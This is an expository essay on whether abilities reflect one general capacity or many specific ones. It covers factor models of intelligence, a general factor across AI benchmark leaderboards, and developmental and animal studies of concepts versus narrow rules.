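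They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the ceilings were unrelated and the abilities did not help one another, the correlations between final levels were close to zero. When they made the ceilings correlate at 0.5, as a general factor would, the final levels also correlated at about 0.5. Then they went back to unrelated ceilings but let the abilities help one another, setting every Mᵢⱼ to 0.05. The correlations were again close to 0.5, and a single factor fitted the results well.

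The equation shows why. With 16 abilities and equal help of 0.05, the final level of an ability works out as

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 ceilings) / 1.05

Each ability therefore depends on its own ceiling with a weight of 1.2 and on each of the other fifteen with a weight of 0.2. The correlation between any two is

(2 × 1.2 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.2²) / (1.2² + 15 × 0.2²) = 1.04 / 2.04 ≈ 0.51

Everyone's sum is a little higher or lower than average by chance, and because the abilities help one another, that difference spreads to all 16. The sum is not a general ability, though. One person may have a high total because of an excellent memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because none of their abilities is particularly weak.

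Under these settings, mutualism is mathematically equivalent to a one-factor model with equal loadings, so correlations can't tell the two apart either. Some other versions of mutualism, such as one in which the abilities help one another in a circle, do not match any factor model.

Mutualism also implies that early childhood scores should predict adult scores poorly, because final levels in the model don't depend on starting levels. The other two models mostly leave out childhood. In a 1949 study, Nancy Bayley found essentially no correlation between children's scores in their first three years and their scores at 18. This supports mutualism, but not decisively, because tests for babies differ so much from tests for adults that they may measure other things.

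### The general factor on AI leaderboards

AI researchers can run the same analysis with models as the subjects and benchmarks as the tests. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did so in 2024 with 591 language models and twelve tests, and found an average correlation of 0.73. They had first tried to sort the tests into abilities that psychologists recognise in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The data did fit a general factor that affected every test, together with a narrower one for reading, writing and subject knowledge. They called the general factor "artificial general ability", and it accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The models' size explained a quarter of the variance in the factor itself. (Size here means the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets.)

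Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such a factor is mostly a proxy for model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models, from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The first factor accounted for 72% of the *common variance*, which is the variation explained by the factors, excluding what is specific to each task. A curve based on size alone explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor.

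Size clearly explains part of the correlation between scores, but Kearns's results don't show that it explains all of it. When he removed the effect of size from every score, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, still a fairly strong positive manifold. He also fitted a model in which size influences the abilities, and two factors of similar weight replaced the dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the common variance. He takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion, but the change seems to have come from the way he rescaled the scores in that analysis, to allow for guessing and for the way they level off near the top and bottom. When he rescaled them without including size, he got almost the same split, 41% and 37%.

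Even if model size explained every correlation between test scores, we still wouldn't know how a large model works. Larger libraries have more books on chemistry and more on opera, so the two counts correlate across libraries, but no book has to cover both subjects. Similarly, extra parameters could improve one general mechanism or add to many separate ones.

Developers of the most advanced models mostly don't publish the models' sizes, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses release dates instead. The data are a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, with twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting. The main results come from the only 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. In an analysis that extracted three factors, the first accounted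 for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor.

Zhu then removed the effect of release date from every score, and the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7. Zhu notes that we would expect scores to rise together whether they reflect a single capability or several that improve together as developers release better models.

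Four of the benchmarks measure economically valuable work, such as professional tasks and multi-step banking workflows. Zhu used two tests to check whether these benchmarks measure anything distinct from general test-taking, a question of construct validity, and got different results.

The *structural* test was whether the four benchmarks formed a factor of their own after the effect of release date was removed, and they did not. Zhu had decided in advance to keep a factor only if it explained more of the variation in scores than a factor usually would in random data of the same size, and only one factor did.

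The *predictive* test holds out one benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. A model's average on those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the held-out economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. So although the structural test detected only one dimension, the three factors contain useful predictive information that a single average misses.

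These results conflict less than they seem to, because with 96 configurations a second factor has to be quite large to stand out from random data, while a modest improvement in prediction is enough to pass the other test. The predictive result held for linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, so the missing information is not specifically economic.

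The number of factors is an unreliable guide to the number of abilities. Zhu cites one study that found three factors among 29 language models and another that found eight among 60, and observes that the count depends as much on the rule for keeping factors as on the data.

### Differences between subjects and the mechanism inside one

A general factor describes how the subjects in a group differ from one another. If a leaderboard contained a hundred identical copies of one model, their scores would differ only by chance, so there would be no correlations between tests and no general factor, even if the model used a single mechanism for everything. But suppose the leaderboard contained old and new models, each a bundle of unrelated skills. If developers improved all the skills from year to year, the general factor would be very strong.

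The factor can still be useful to someone choosing between models on Zhu's leaderboard, who could predict a model's missing score quite well from the average of its other scores. But a strong general factor does not show that any one model or person has a single general mechanism, just as a success rate averaged over many learners does not show how any one of them learned.

Finding out about the mechanism requires changing one ability and seeing what happens to the rest. Van der Maas and colleagues say that experiments would be the ideal way to show that one ability helps another. But training people on one test and then giving them the others would not separate Spearman's model from Thomson's very well. If practising test 1 from the table of four raises g, the other three tests improve in proportion to their loadings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. If practice instead strengthens the 360 bonds behind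 test 1, the other tests improve because they share some of those bonds, and the expected gains, measured in standard deviations, are in the same proportion.

An experimenter would learn more from training people on something much narrower. In Thomson's model, a person who strengthens a single bond will improve only on the tests that use it, whatever the tests' loadings. An improvement in g must raise scores on every test that depends on g. If only the trained task improves, a supporter of g can reply that the practice affected only a specific skill. A more informative result would be clear gains on some highly loaded tests and none on others.

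Under mutualism, the result of a training experiment also depends on when the abilities are tested. In the simulated minds with 16 abilities, raising one ability's ceiling by one unit eventually raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. But the others take time to grow, so an experimenter who tested them right after the training would find little or no gain.

These experiments are hard to do with people, who can't be copied and keep learning other things during the experiment. A developer can copy an AI model exactly, train one copy on a single narrow skill and compare both copies on tests of other skills. The training would have to leave out anything else that might help on those tests, such as practice with their answer format.

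## One overarching concept or many context-specific generalisations

A general factor describes how people or AI models differ from one another, so we can't infer from it how any one of them organises knowledge. Suppose two children both expect a tall toy to show above a low wall and to stick out of a shallow box. One may have a single idea about height that covers walls, boxes and anything else that hides things, while the other may have learned a fact about walls and, months later, a separate fact about boxes.

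The single idea is an *overarching concept*, one representation that many situations activate and many responses use. The fact about boxes is a *context-specific generalisation*. It covers boxes the child has never seen, so it is more than a memory of particular boxes, but it does not cover walls or lids, where the same principle holds. A child may learn such rules one after another, a process called *sequential generalisation*, and eventually cover everything the concept covers. That child can then be very hard to tell from one who has the concept.

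### Nine links or six

The standard argument for an overarching state comes from work on thirsty rats. The psychologist Neal Miller pointed out in 1959 that an experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or giving it salt solution. The rat then drinks more, presses a bar faster to get water, and puts up with more bitter quinine in the water before it stops drinking. There are two ways to connect the treatments with the responses:

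| Structure | Links | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | No water → drinks more, presses faster, tolerates quinine; dry food → the same three; salt → the same three | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| One state in between | No water, dry food, salt → thirst → drinks more, presses faster, tolerates quinine | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Thirst is an *intervening variable* here, a single internal state placed between several inputs and several responses to explain how they are linked. With n kinds of input and m kinds of response, separate rules need n × m links, while an intervening variable needs n + m. For ten inputs and ten responses, that is 100 links with separate rules and 20 with an intervening variable. But for two inputs and two responses both structures need four links, and with only one response the intervening variable needs one more link than separate rules do.

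Whiten's 1996 chapter *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* extended the argument to apes and young children. An animal might have a separate rule for every sign that another animal has seen some food, and for every use it makes of that information. If it instead treats all those signs as evidence of one state, and draws on that state for many purposes, Whiten thinks it makes sense to say it is reading minds as well as behaviour.

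Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk were not persuaded. Fitzpatrick reports in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy* that they objected to a concept of seeing because it only adds a step to what the animal has to notice anyway. Povinelli and Henley later objected to a concept of force on much the same grounds. Which side has the better case seems to depend on the number of links. If an experiment measures a single response, such as which piece of food an ape takes, Povinelli and Vonk are right that the extra state saves no links. It starts to save them when the same information guides several different responses.

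Even then, the count doesn't show what the state represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), Derek Penn and Povinelli accept that chimpanzees use intervening variables but hold that these are "behavioral, rather than mental". An ape could group many cues into a category such as "has a clear line to the food" without any idea of what seeing is.

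Thirst turned out to be less unified than in Miller's diagram. An animal drinks when its cells lose water and also when it loses fluid from outside the cells, and physiologists can correct either loss alone. In rats that had gone 24 hours without water, restoring the water in the cells cut drinking by about 65%, while restoring the fluid outside them cut it by about 20%. A state that looks like one thing may have several parts that researchers can detect only by changing them one at a time.

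### From fewer links to better predictions

A diagram with fewer arrows is tidier, but that is not obviously a reason to believe it. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, offers a better reason, which comes from the statistics of prediction. A model with many adjustable numbers can fit accidents in the data and then predict new data badly. The Akaike Information Criterion corrects for this:

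Estimated predictive accuracy = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is how many numbers the model adjusts to fit the data. Suppose a child answers 40 questions in each of three contexts. A unified model uses one number, the chance of a right answer in any context. A divided model uses three, one for each context, so it always fits at least as well, but its penalty is higher by 2.

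| Right answers out of 40 in each context | Gain in fit from dividing | Extra penalty | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 30, 32 | 0.5 | 2 | Unified model |
| 24, 30, 36 | 5.1 | 2 | Divided model |

Sober compares models of chimpanzees in the same way. One model has two adjustable numbers, for what a chimpanzee does when it believes a rival has or has not seen the food. The other has six, a pair for each of three kinds of observable situation. The six-number model must therefore make the data more than about 55 times as probable (e⁴) to get the better score. Sober also uses this comparison to revise Morgan's canon. Whether a model mentions "higher" or "lower" faculties doesn't affect the penalty, so a higher faculty that replaces several lower-level numbers can make the model simpler.

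The criterion estimates how well a model will predict, and Sober says explicitly that a false model sometimes predicts better than a true one. A child with three separate rules, all learned about equally well, would also produce 28, 30 and 32. So the score can justify using the unified model without showing that the child has one concept. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck thinks Sober's argument does not answer the sceptics, according to the *Symposium on Hayley Clatterbuck* (2015). She applies the criterion to the models that chimpanzees themselves use to predict behaviour, and argues that mind-reading would give them an advantage. This is a reason such a concept might evolve, but animals do not always have the concepts that would be useful to them.

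### Where the two structures predict different results

An intervening variable reduces how much a subject has to learn in a new context. If a rat learns that a new food makes it thirsty, that one link connects the food with all three responses. A subject with a concept should therefore be able to succeed on the first trial in a new context, while a subject with separate rules has to learn again. But success on the first trial is ambiguous, because the new context may look enough like an old one for the old rule to apply. Failure is ambiguous too, since a subject may have the concept and not realise that it is relevant.

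A concept should also allow *improvement everywhere at once*. If a child discovers that height matters and stores this as one idea, tasks with walls, boxes and lids should all become easier in the same week. But the same would happen if the child had become more attentive or begun to understand the questions. A concept can also improve while success in one context lags because that context puts more strain on memory.

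Sober proposes a test that relies on *responses that vary together when the input stays the same*. He set out a procedure of this kind in *Black box inference* (1998), and Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, explains why it needs at least two responses. With one stimulus and one response, the frequencies are the same whether or not anything comes between them. With two responses, they can differ. Imagine that a situation activates some internal state half the time, that each of two responses follows in 80% of cases when the state is active, and that each occurs in 20% of cases when it is not. Each response then occurs half the time, and both occur together with probability

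0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34

If the situation triggered the two responses by separate routes, they would occur together in only 25% of trials (0.5 × 0.5), or 50 trials out of 200 rather than 68.

Hunger or alertness could produce the same excess correlation, so an experimenter would also want a response that depends on alertness but not on the concept. To compare his models of chimpanzees, Sober assumes that the situation always fixes what the ape believes. If so, the belief never varies while the situation stays the same, and the two responses will not show the excess. The correlation test therefore works only if that assumption is false.

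Finally, someone with a concept can *use it in inference*. A child who understands height can see a toy stick out of one box, watch it disappear into another, and conclude that the second box is deeper. The rule "a tall toy sticks out of a shallow box" does not by itself let the child infer a box's depth from how the toy fits. A sceptic can say that the child has learned a rule for that too, and a child who fails may have the concept but be unable to keep all the steps in mind.

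### Height behind a screen, in a box and under a cover

The psychologist Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues have found that infants form surprisingly narrow generalisations in their first year. The researchers show infants possible and impossible events and time how long the infants look at each. If infants look longer at the impossible event, the researchers infer that the infants expected something else to happen.

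In 2001 Susan Hespos and Baillargeon lowered a tall cylinder with a knob on top either behind an occluder, an object that blocks the view, or into a container, until only the knob showed. This was possible when the occluder or container was as tall as the cylinder and impossible when it was much shorter. At four and a half months, infants looked longer at the impossible event behind the occluder, but not at the one in the container, though the two looked very similar. Infants did not detect the impossible containment until about seven and a half months. Later work by Su-hua Wang, Baillargeon and Sarah Paterson extended the sequence:

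| Event | Age at which infants take height into account |
|---|---|
| An object goes behind an occluder | about 3½ months |
| An object goes into a container | about 7½ months |
| A cover comes down over an object | about 12 months |
| An object goes into a tube | about 14 months |

Infants used height to predict what a container would hide, but they were nearly twice as old before they did the same for a tube, which is just a container without a bottom. Baillargeon concluded that infants sort events into categories and learn which features matter separately for each category.

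The gap appears in infants' reaching as well as their looking, which suggests that it does not just reflect where they like to look. Hespos and Baillargeon let infants search for a tall toy frog. At six months, infants reached for a tall screen rather than a short one but showed no such preference between a tall and a short container. By seven and a half months, they chose the tall container too.

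Wang and Baillargeon then tried to teach nine-month-olds about height in covering events, three months before infants usually learn this. The infants watched tall covers hide a tall object and short covers leave part of it showing. Afterwards they detected an impossible covering event. The teaching failed when the infants had learned that all the covers were equally shallow inside, because a cover's outer height could then no longer explain how much it hid. The infants seem to have needed a reason for the pattern in order to learn from it.

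Another experiment by Wang and Baillargeon makes it harder to say that younger infants lack the general idea. Eight-month-olds saw a short cover slide in front of a tall object and then come down over it. Infants of this age already register height in occlusion events, where one object moves in front of another. After seeing the occlusion event, they detected the impossible covering event without any teaching, because they could use the heights they had already registered. In 2021 Yi Lin, Baillargeon and colleagues found a similar effect when infants first saw a row of objects that differed in the relevant feature.

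On Baillargeon's account, infants expect from the start, as a general principle, that objects persist and keep their properties. They then learn piece by piece which features to include when they reason about each kind of event. This account fits the priming experiments better than the idea that infants learn a new law of physics for each category. It also implies that failure with covers at nine months is weak evidence that an infant lacks the principle.

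Traces of the categories remain in adults, even though adults know that tall things don't fit under short covers. Brent Strickland and Brian Scholl reported in 2015 that adults watching objects go into containers noticed changes in width better than changes in height. They showed no such difference when the objects went behind occluders, and most had not noticed that there were two kinds of event. Infants also use width before height with containers.

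There are rival accounts of where the knowledge comes from. *Mechanisms of Cognitive Development* (Sloutsky, 2010) introduces a collection of papers in which Scott Johnson argues that infants learn to perceive partly hidden objects. At first they need several cues together, such as aligned edges, a small gap and common motion, and later they manage without some of them. Linda Smith and colleagues add that a general habit of attending to whatever has been useful in a given context can produce knowledge that looks specialised. Looking times are also more suspect than they were in 2001, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several failed replications in research on whether infants understand other people's beliefs. Those failures concern a different subject, and the frog experiment did not depend on looking times, but they are a reason to trust the order of the ages more than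 the exact months.

### Learning "one", "two" and "three"

Children who can recite the numbers to ten often can't hand over three toys. In the early 1990s Karen Wynn studied this with a task now called Give-a-Number, in which an adult asks for one toy fish, then two, and so on. A child of two and a half may give one fish when asked for one, and a handful when asked for any other number. Some months later the same child gives two correctly but still grabs a handful for three. Later still, the child learns "three", and sometimes "four". A child can know what "two" means without knowing what "three" means, so children seem to learn each word separately.

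Then, usually between three and a half and four, the child starts to count out whatever number the adult asks for, within the range they can count. Psychologists say that such a child knows the *cardinal principle*, which is that the last word of a count gives the number of things in the set.

Susan Carey argued that the change comes from a general insight. The child notices that each step from "one" to "two" to "three" adds one object, and concludes that this holds for the whole list. In 2008 Barbara Sarnecka and Carey told children how many objects were in a box, added one or two more, and asked them to choose between the next number word and the one after it. Children who knew the cardinal principle did better than those who knew only the first few number words, as Carey's account predicts.

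If the insight covers the whole list, it should apply to 25 as well as to 5. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested this in 2012 with 84 children who knew the cardinal principle by Wynn's criteria. Many did not know which of two numbers in their own count list was larger, or that adding one object leads to the next number. They did best with very small numbers and worse with numbers around 25, even if they could count past 30. Davidson, Eng and Barner concluded that the knowledge is at first specific to particular numbers. Pierina Cheung, Miriam Rubenson and Barner followed this up in 2017 with 100 children aged four to seven. Children were about five and a half or six before they could say which number results from adding one to any number they could count to, roughly two years after they had learned to count out sets.

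Someone who believes children have the insight early can reply that large numbers make the question harder for reasons unrelated to the principle. To say that 24 and one more make 25, a child has to find the word after "twenty-four" without starting from one. Davidson, Eng and Barner found that children who could count higher did better, which would happen whether practice with the list was building the idea or only making it easier to express. The reply is less convincing for the children who did not know which of two familiar numbers was larger.

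Attila Krajcsi and Bert Reynvoet reported in 2024 that some children whom researchers usually class as knowing the cardinal principle can give five or six objects but not larger numbers in their count list. These children could correctly compare only the numbers they could give. If studies of "cardinal-principle knowers" include such children, some of the patchy results may come from children who have not yet learned the principle. But the finding also extends the word-by-word stage beyond "four", which makes the learning look even more gradual.

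Children do seem to acquire some of the knowledge together. In a 2013 study, Sarnecka and Charles Wright found that children tended to understand both the cardinal principle and the fact that sets which match one to one have the same number, or neither. They tested only five and six, so the result shows that children learn several ideas about a number together, but not that they do so for all numbers. By 2019 Carey and Barner were writing jointly that children learn the small numbers from small sets and the larger ones by mastering the logic of counting.

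Most plausibly, the counting procedure becomes general before the child's understanding of it does. A four-year-old can count out fish, buttons or steps, and a test of only that skill would give good reason to credit the child with a general capacity. But the same child may not know that 25 is one more than 24. Similarly, older children can discover a new addition strategy and at first use it on only some of the sums where it would help.

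### Several copies of one mechanism

In *Duplications and domain-generality*, the psychologist Ansgar Endress (2019) calls a mechanism *domain-bound* if separate copies of it perform the same computation in different domains, such as language, vision and smell. Such a structure is neither one concept nor a collection of unrelated rules. His main example is noticing repetition. People hear that the last syllable repeats in "dubaba", and they also detect repeated shapes. Ducklings and bees can detect sameness too. Even within language, however, people detect repetition among some kinds of items and not others, which would be odd if this apparently general ability came from a single detector.

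Evolution often copies a part and then modifies the copy. Old World monkeys and apes acquired three-colour vision when a gene for a light-sensitive protein duplicated, and the brain regions that songbirds use to learn songs may be copies of older regions for movement. Endress suggests that circuits for detecting sameness could have spread similarly. A copied circuit already has most of its connections, so it can be useful in a new domain without much change.

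In the diagram of links, a domain-bound mechanism has a small hub for each domain and no hub that joins them. Within vision, it could therefore pass every test for an overarching concept: success with new shapes, improvement with all shapes at once, and responses that vary together. Between domains, however, training on shapes should not help with syllables, and people who are good at detecting repetition in one domain should not be especially good at it in another.

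Weak correlations between domains are therefore evidence for separate copies, but measurement error, Spearman's old problem, also weakens correlations. If each of two tests has a reliability of 0.4, meaning that 40% of the variation in its scores is real and the rest is noise, the scores will correlate at only 0.4 even if both tests measure the same ability. Supporting Endress's claim requires reliable tests, or a case in which training or injury changes one copy but not the other.

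### How several causes become one

Specific rules may also merge. A child could begin with one rule about boxes and another about lids, notice what they have in common, and replace both with a single rule. Zheng and Gentner (2026) studied one part of this process, how children come to prefer a single broad cause to several specific ones.

In one experiment, children saw four pictures of carrot gardens. Two gardens had brown soil and healthy carrots. Two had red soil and sick carrots, but one of these also had a broken sprinkler and the other was in the shade of a large tree. A child could therefore explain all four gardens either by blaming the red soil for both failures or by blaming lack of water for one and lack of sunlight for the other.

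The test gardens separated soil from water and sunlight: the sprinkler and the tree were now on brown soil, and the red soil had a doghouse or some rocks. The child predicted whether each garden would grow healthy or sick carrots and scored one point for every prediction that followed the soil. Children who consistently blamed the soil scored 4, those who consistently blamed water and sunlight scored 0, and guessing gave 2 on average.

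| Age | Asked at the start to explain | Opportunity to compare the training gardens | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | Yes | Gardens stayed in view | 3.41 |
| 5–6 | Yes | One garden at a time | 1.16 |
| 5–6 | No | Gardens stayed in view | 2.15 |
| 4 | Yes | Gardens stayed in view | 1.29 |
| 4 | Yes | Experimenter grouped the gardens and asked what was alike | 3.00 |

Among the five- and six-year-olds who were asked to explain, 19 of 26 followed the soil on all four predictions when they could see the gardens together, but only 3 of 25 did so when they had seen them one at a time. Of those 25, 14 followed the specific causes every time. Seeing the gardens together was not enough for children who weren't asked to explain, and four-year-olds needed direct encouragement to compare. Zheng and Gentner conclude that trying to explain leads children to compare cases, and that comparison reveals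 what the cases share.

They doubt that memory explains the result, since nearly all the children remembered which gardens had sick carrots. But they checked memory with each garden in front of the child. During the predictions, only the children who could compare still had the training gardens beside them. The others had to remember which soil had gone with which outcome, which the check did not measure. For the four-year-olds, the experimenter changed the layout, order and instructions together, so it is unclear which of these helped. Their predictions also changed more than their explanations. At the end, 14 of the 29 children who received encouragement gave soil as the only cause, against 8 of the 28 who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

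The children's broad cause was broad only in that it covered both sick gardens. "Red soil" is a visible feature, and a child can use it without knowing how soil affects carrots. The specific explanations were in some ways more thoughtful, because plants do need water and light. The experiment also took about ten minutes, so it shows what makes children choose a broad cause over specific ones, but not how they combine rules they have relied on for months.

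Comparison can also help people notice a pattern in examples that share no visible feature. Zheng and Gentner describe a study in which Micah Goldwater and Dedre Gentner asked college students to sort descriptions of events. The students mostly grouped them by subject, even after reading explanations of the causal patterns. Comparing parallel examples made them more likely to notice, for instance, that global warming and an economic process could share the same kind of feedback loop. Younger children have difficulty seeing shared structure even in simple machines. Rett, Goldwater and Walker, in *Reasoning about similar causal structures among mechanical systems*, found that six- and seven-year-olds spontaneously matched machines in which causes were linked in the same way, but four- and five-year-olds did not.

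Goldwater (2021) notes that three-month-old infants can learn abstract relations with little training, and that adults seem to learn about a new causal system at several levels of abstraction at once, so learning may not always run from narrow rules to broad ones. He argues that step-by-step abstraction reappears when the material becomes more complicated. The gardens would fit this account if four gardens with two features each are already complicated for a four-year-old.

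In *The dependence of children's generalization on episodic memory varies with age*, Karjack, Newcombe and Ngo (2025) taught 121 children aged three to eight narrow and broad rules together by showing them a series of animals moving into two towns. All the mammals went to one town and all the birds to the other, and each species had its own place within its town. Horses, for example, always lived by the castle. The children then guessed where new animals would live. A new horse tested the narrow rule about horses, and a pig, a species they had not seen, tested the broad rule about mammals.

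Children who remembered more precisely where individual animals lived did better with new members of a familiar species, and this link grew stronger with age. Karjack and colleagues found no such link for new species. This suggests that children do not have to work out the broad rule from their memories of particular animals each time they use it, though failing to detect a link does not prove that the two are independent. The children's mistakes also support this interpretation. When they put a new horse in the wrong place, they chose the right town slightly more often than the wrong one, so some of them knew where mammals lived before they knew where horses did.

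## Tests on which the two accounts disagree

In the study of animals moving into two towns, some children put a new horse in the wrong place but the right town. That mistake showed more about what they had learned than a count of correct answers could. As long as a general account and a narrow one predict the same results, the likelihood ratio stays at 1, so a tester has to find or build a case where they disagree.

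### Errors on the balance scale

An experimenter puts a pile of identical weights on each arm of a balance scale while a pin holds the arms still. The child predicts whether the scale will tip left, tip right or stay level when the pin comes out. To get this right every time, the child has to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre and compare the products.

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules, which Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, describe:

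- **Rule I:** compare only the number of weights.
- **Rule II:** compare the number of weights, and look at distance only if the numbers are equal.
- **Rule III:** always consider both, and guess if they point to different sides.
- **Rule IV:** multiply and compare.

Siegler designed six types of problem so that each rule would produce its own pattern of errors. In the three conflict types, one side has more weights and the other side's weights are farther out. A child who guesses among the three possible answers is right a third of the time.

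| Type of problem | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, same distances | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Different weights, same distances | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same weights, different distances | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict: side with more weights falls | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict: side with greater distance falls | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
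| Conflict: scale stays level | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Average, with equal numbers of each type | 50% | 67% | 67% | 100% |

Rule II and Rule III both give 67%, but the answers differ on the conflict problems. With four problems of each type, a child using Rule II chooses the side with more weights on all 12 conflict problems. A child who was guessing would do that about once in 531,000 tests (3¹²). A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III also drops from 100% to 33% on one type of problem, while the total score stays the same.

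Children sometimes slip when applying a rule, so researchers have to decide how many exceptions to allow. Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups children by their patterns of answers and estimates how often each group slips. The groups mostly matched Siegler's rules, but many children aged 11 and older used a method he had not listed, such as adding weight and distance when they should have multiplied them.

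If the left arm has three weights at distance 2 and the right arm has two weights at distance 4, multiplying gives 6 against 8 and adding gives 5 against 6, so both methods correctly predict that the right side will fall. With five weights at distance 1 against two at distance 3, multiplying gives 5 against 6 and adding gives 6 against 5, so only the child who multiplies is right. On a test full of problems like the first, a child who adds and a child who multiplies would both be classified as using Rule IV. Siegler's six problem types separate his four rules, but they separate other methods only if the tester chooses numbers for which those methods give different predictions.

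Some pairs of methods always give the same answers, so answers alone can't separate them. Jansen and colleagues describe children who imagine sliding the larger pile outwards, removing one weight at each step, until the two sides match in number or in distance. Each step adds one to the distance and takes one from the weights, so the sum of the two stays the same, and these children always give the same answer as children who add weight and distance. A tester would need some other measure, such as response times. Response times have already complicated the picture of Rule II, because children using it took unexpectedly long over conflict problems, where the rule doesn't use distance. They were apparently noticing distance without letting it affect their answers.

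Knowing which rule a child uses also helps predict what the child will learn. In a study of 420 children, Jansen and colleagues found that training problems chosen to suit the child's current rule helped children who used Rule I but not those who used Rule II. Telling children when they were wrong changed both groups, but only those who had started with Rule I still showed the improvement two weeks later.

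### A trap that can't catch anything

Researchers can also change the apparatus so that a fixed rule no longer works. In 1994, Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave capuchin monkeys the trap-tube task. It uses a clear horizontal tube with a trap in the middle and food on one side of the trap. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, and if it pushes from the wrong end, the food falls into the trap. One capuchin learned to solve the task reliably, as did three of nine chimpanzees in two later studies.

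An animal might succeed by understanding traps or by following a rule such as "push from the end farther from the food", which always works if the trap is in the middle. To test for such a rule, experimenters turned the tube over so that the trap pointed upwards and could catch nothing. An animal that understood traps would supposedly stop caring which end it used. Megan, a chimpanzee, still pushed from the farther end in 39 of 40 trials, and the experimenters concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked.

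In 2005 psychologists gave similar problems to adult humans, who also tended to push from the farther end when there was no need to. They then showed 19 adults drawings of a table with two rakes, each of which could pull in a piece of food. One side of the table had a hole, placed where the food could not fall in. The side without the hole was chosen by 15 adults in one version and 16 in another, whereas chimpanzees had shown no significant preference in the same arrangements. If avoiding a harmless hole is taken as a sign of not understanding gravity, as in the logic of the control, the chimpanzees understood gravity better than the adults did, although most of those chimpanzees had failed when food could fall into the hole.

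The control is weak because avoiding a harmless trap has no disadvantage. Even someone who knows exactly what holes do may prefer to avoid one, so avoidance is consistent with both accounts.

Moving the trap off-centre makes a better test than turning it upside down. If the food lies between the trap and the middle of the tube, pushing from the end farther from the food sends it into the trap. The successful capuchin kept using its rule and got the food in only 20% of these trials. Two chimpanzees did much better, one with a single mistake and the other with three in 30 trials. Their mistakes came early, so they may have had one fixed rule and quickly replaced it with another. Even so, the new position showed a difference between the capuchin and the chimpanzees that the upside-down trap could not have shown.

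### Choosing between B and D

If Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Zoe, then Leo is taller than Zoe. Psychologists call this *transitive inference*. To test it in animals, they train an animal on pairs of arbitrary pictures, giving it food for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. Then they show it B and D together for the first time.

The test pairs B with D because each is right in one pair and wrong in another. A and E would be useless here, since A has always earned food and E never has. Rats, pigeons and monkeys reliably choose B, as they would if they had arranged the pictures in a mental order.

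Allen (2006), in *Transitive inference in animals*, explains how reward history alone might produce the same choice. According to *value transfer* theory, a picture that earns nothing picks up some of the value of the better picture beside it. B appeared beside A, which always paid, while D appeared beside C, which paid only half the time. Suppose each picture's own value is the share of its pairs in which it is correct, and it gains a fifth of the value of the better picture it appeared with:

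B = 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70

C = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.64

D = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.64 ≈ 0.63

An animal that simply takes the more valuable picture will choose B. Thomas Zentall and Lou Sherburne found direct evidence that value transfers. They taught pigeons only two pairs. Choosing A over B always earned food, choosing C over D earned food half the time, and choosing B or D never did. Nothing linked the two pairs into a series, but the pigeons still tended to prefer B to D.

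B and D may not have been rewarded equally often, because the animal's own choices affect how often each is rewarded. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* points out that an animal may rarely choose B over A by mistake, because A is so clearly the better option. In 100 trials with each pair, for example, an animal might wrongly pick B over A 5 times and rightly pick B over C 80 times, so B would be rewarded in 80 of 85 choices, or 94%. If it wrongly picked D over C 20 times and rightly picked D over E 95 times, D would be rewarded in 95 of 115 choices, or 83%.

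A longer list makes value transfer less convincing. With seven pictures, A to G, an experimenter can test C against E. The neighbours of both pictures are each the correct choice half the time. Value could still pass from A to B and then to C, but in the worked example the difference in value between C and E is only a fifth of that between B and D. Allen notes that a supporter of value transfer could keep extending the chain of transfers, though this becomes steadily less plausible.

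### Making reward point the wrong way

A more direct method is to arrange the rewards so that they favour the wrong picture. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Olga Lazareva and Edward Wasserman taught pigeons the usual four pairs, then gave them hundreds of extra trials with only D and E. By the end, choosing D had been rewarded far more often than choosing B. The pigeons still chose B over D, whereas computer models that learned from reward associations fell to chance or began to favour D. *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* (Camarena, García-Leal and colleagues, 2018) reports that pigeons also still preferred B to D after extra training on C over D, even though this training disrupted their performance on the pairs they had learned.

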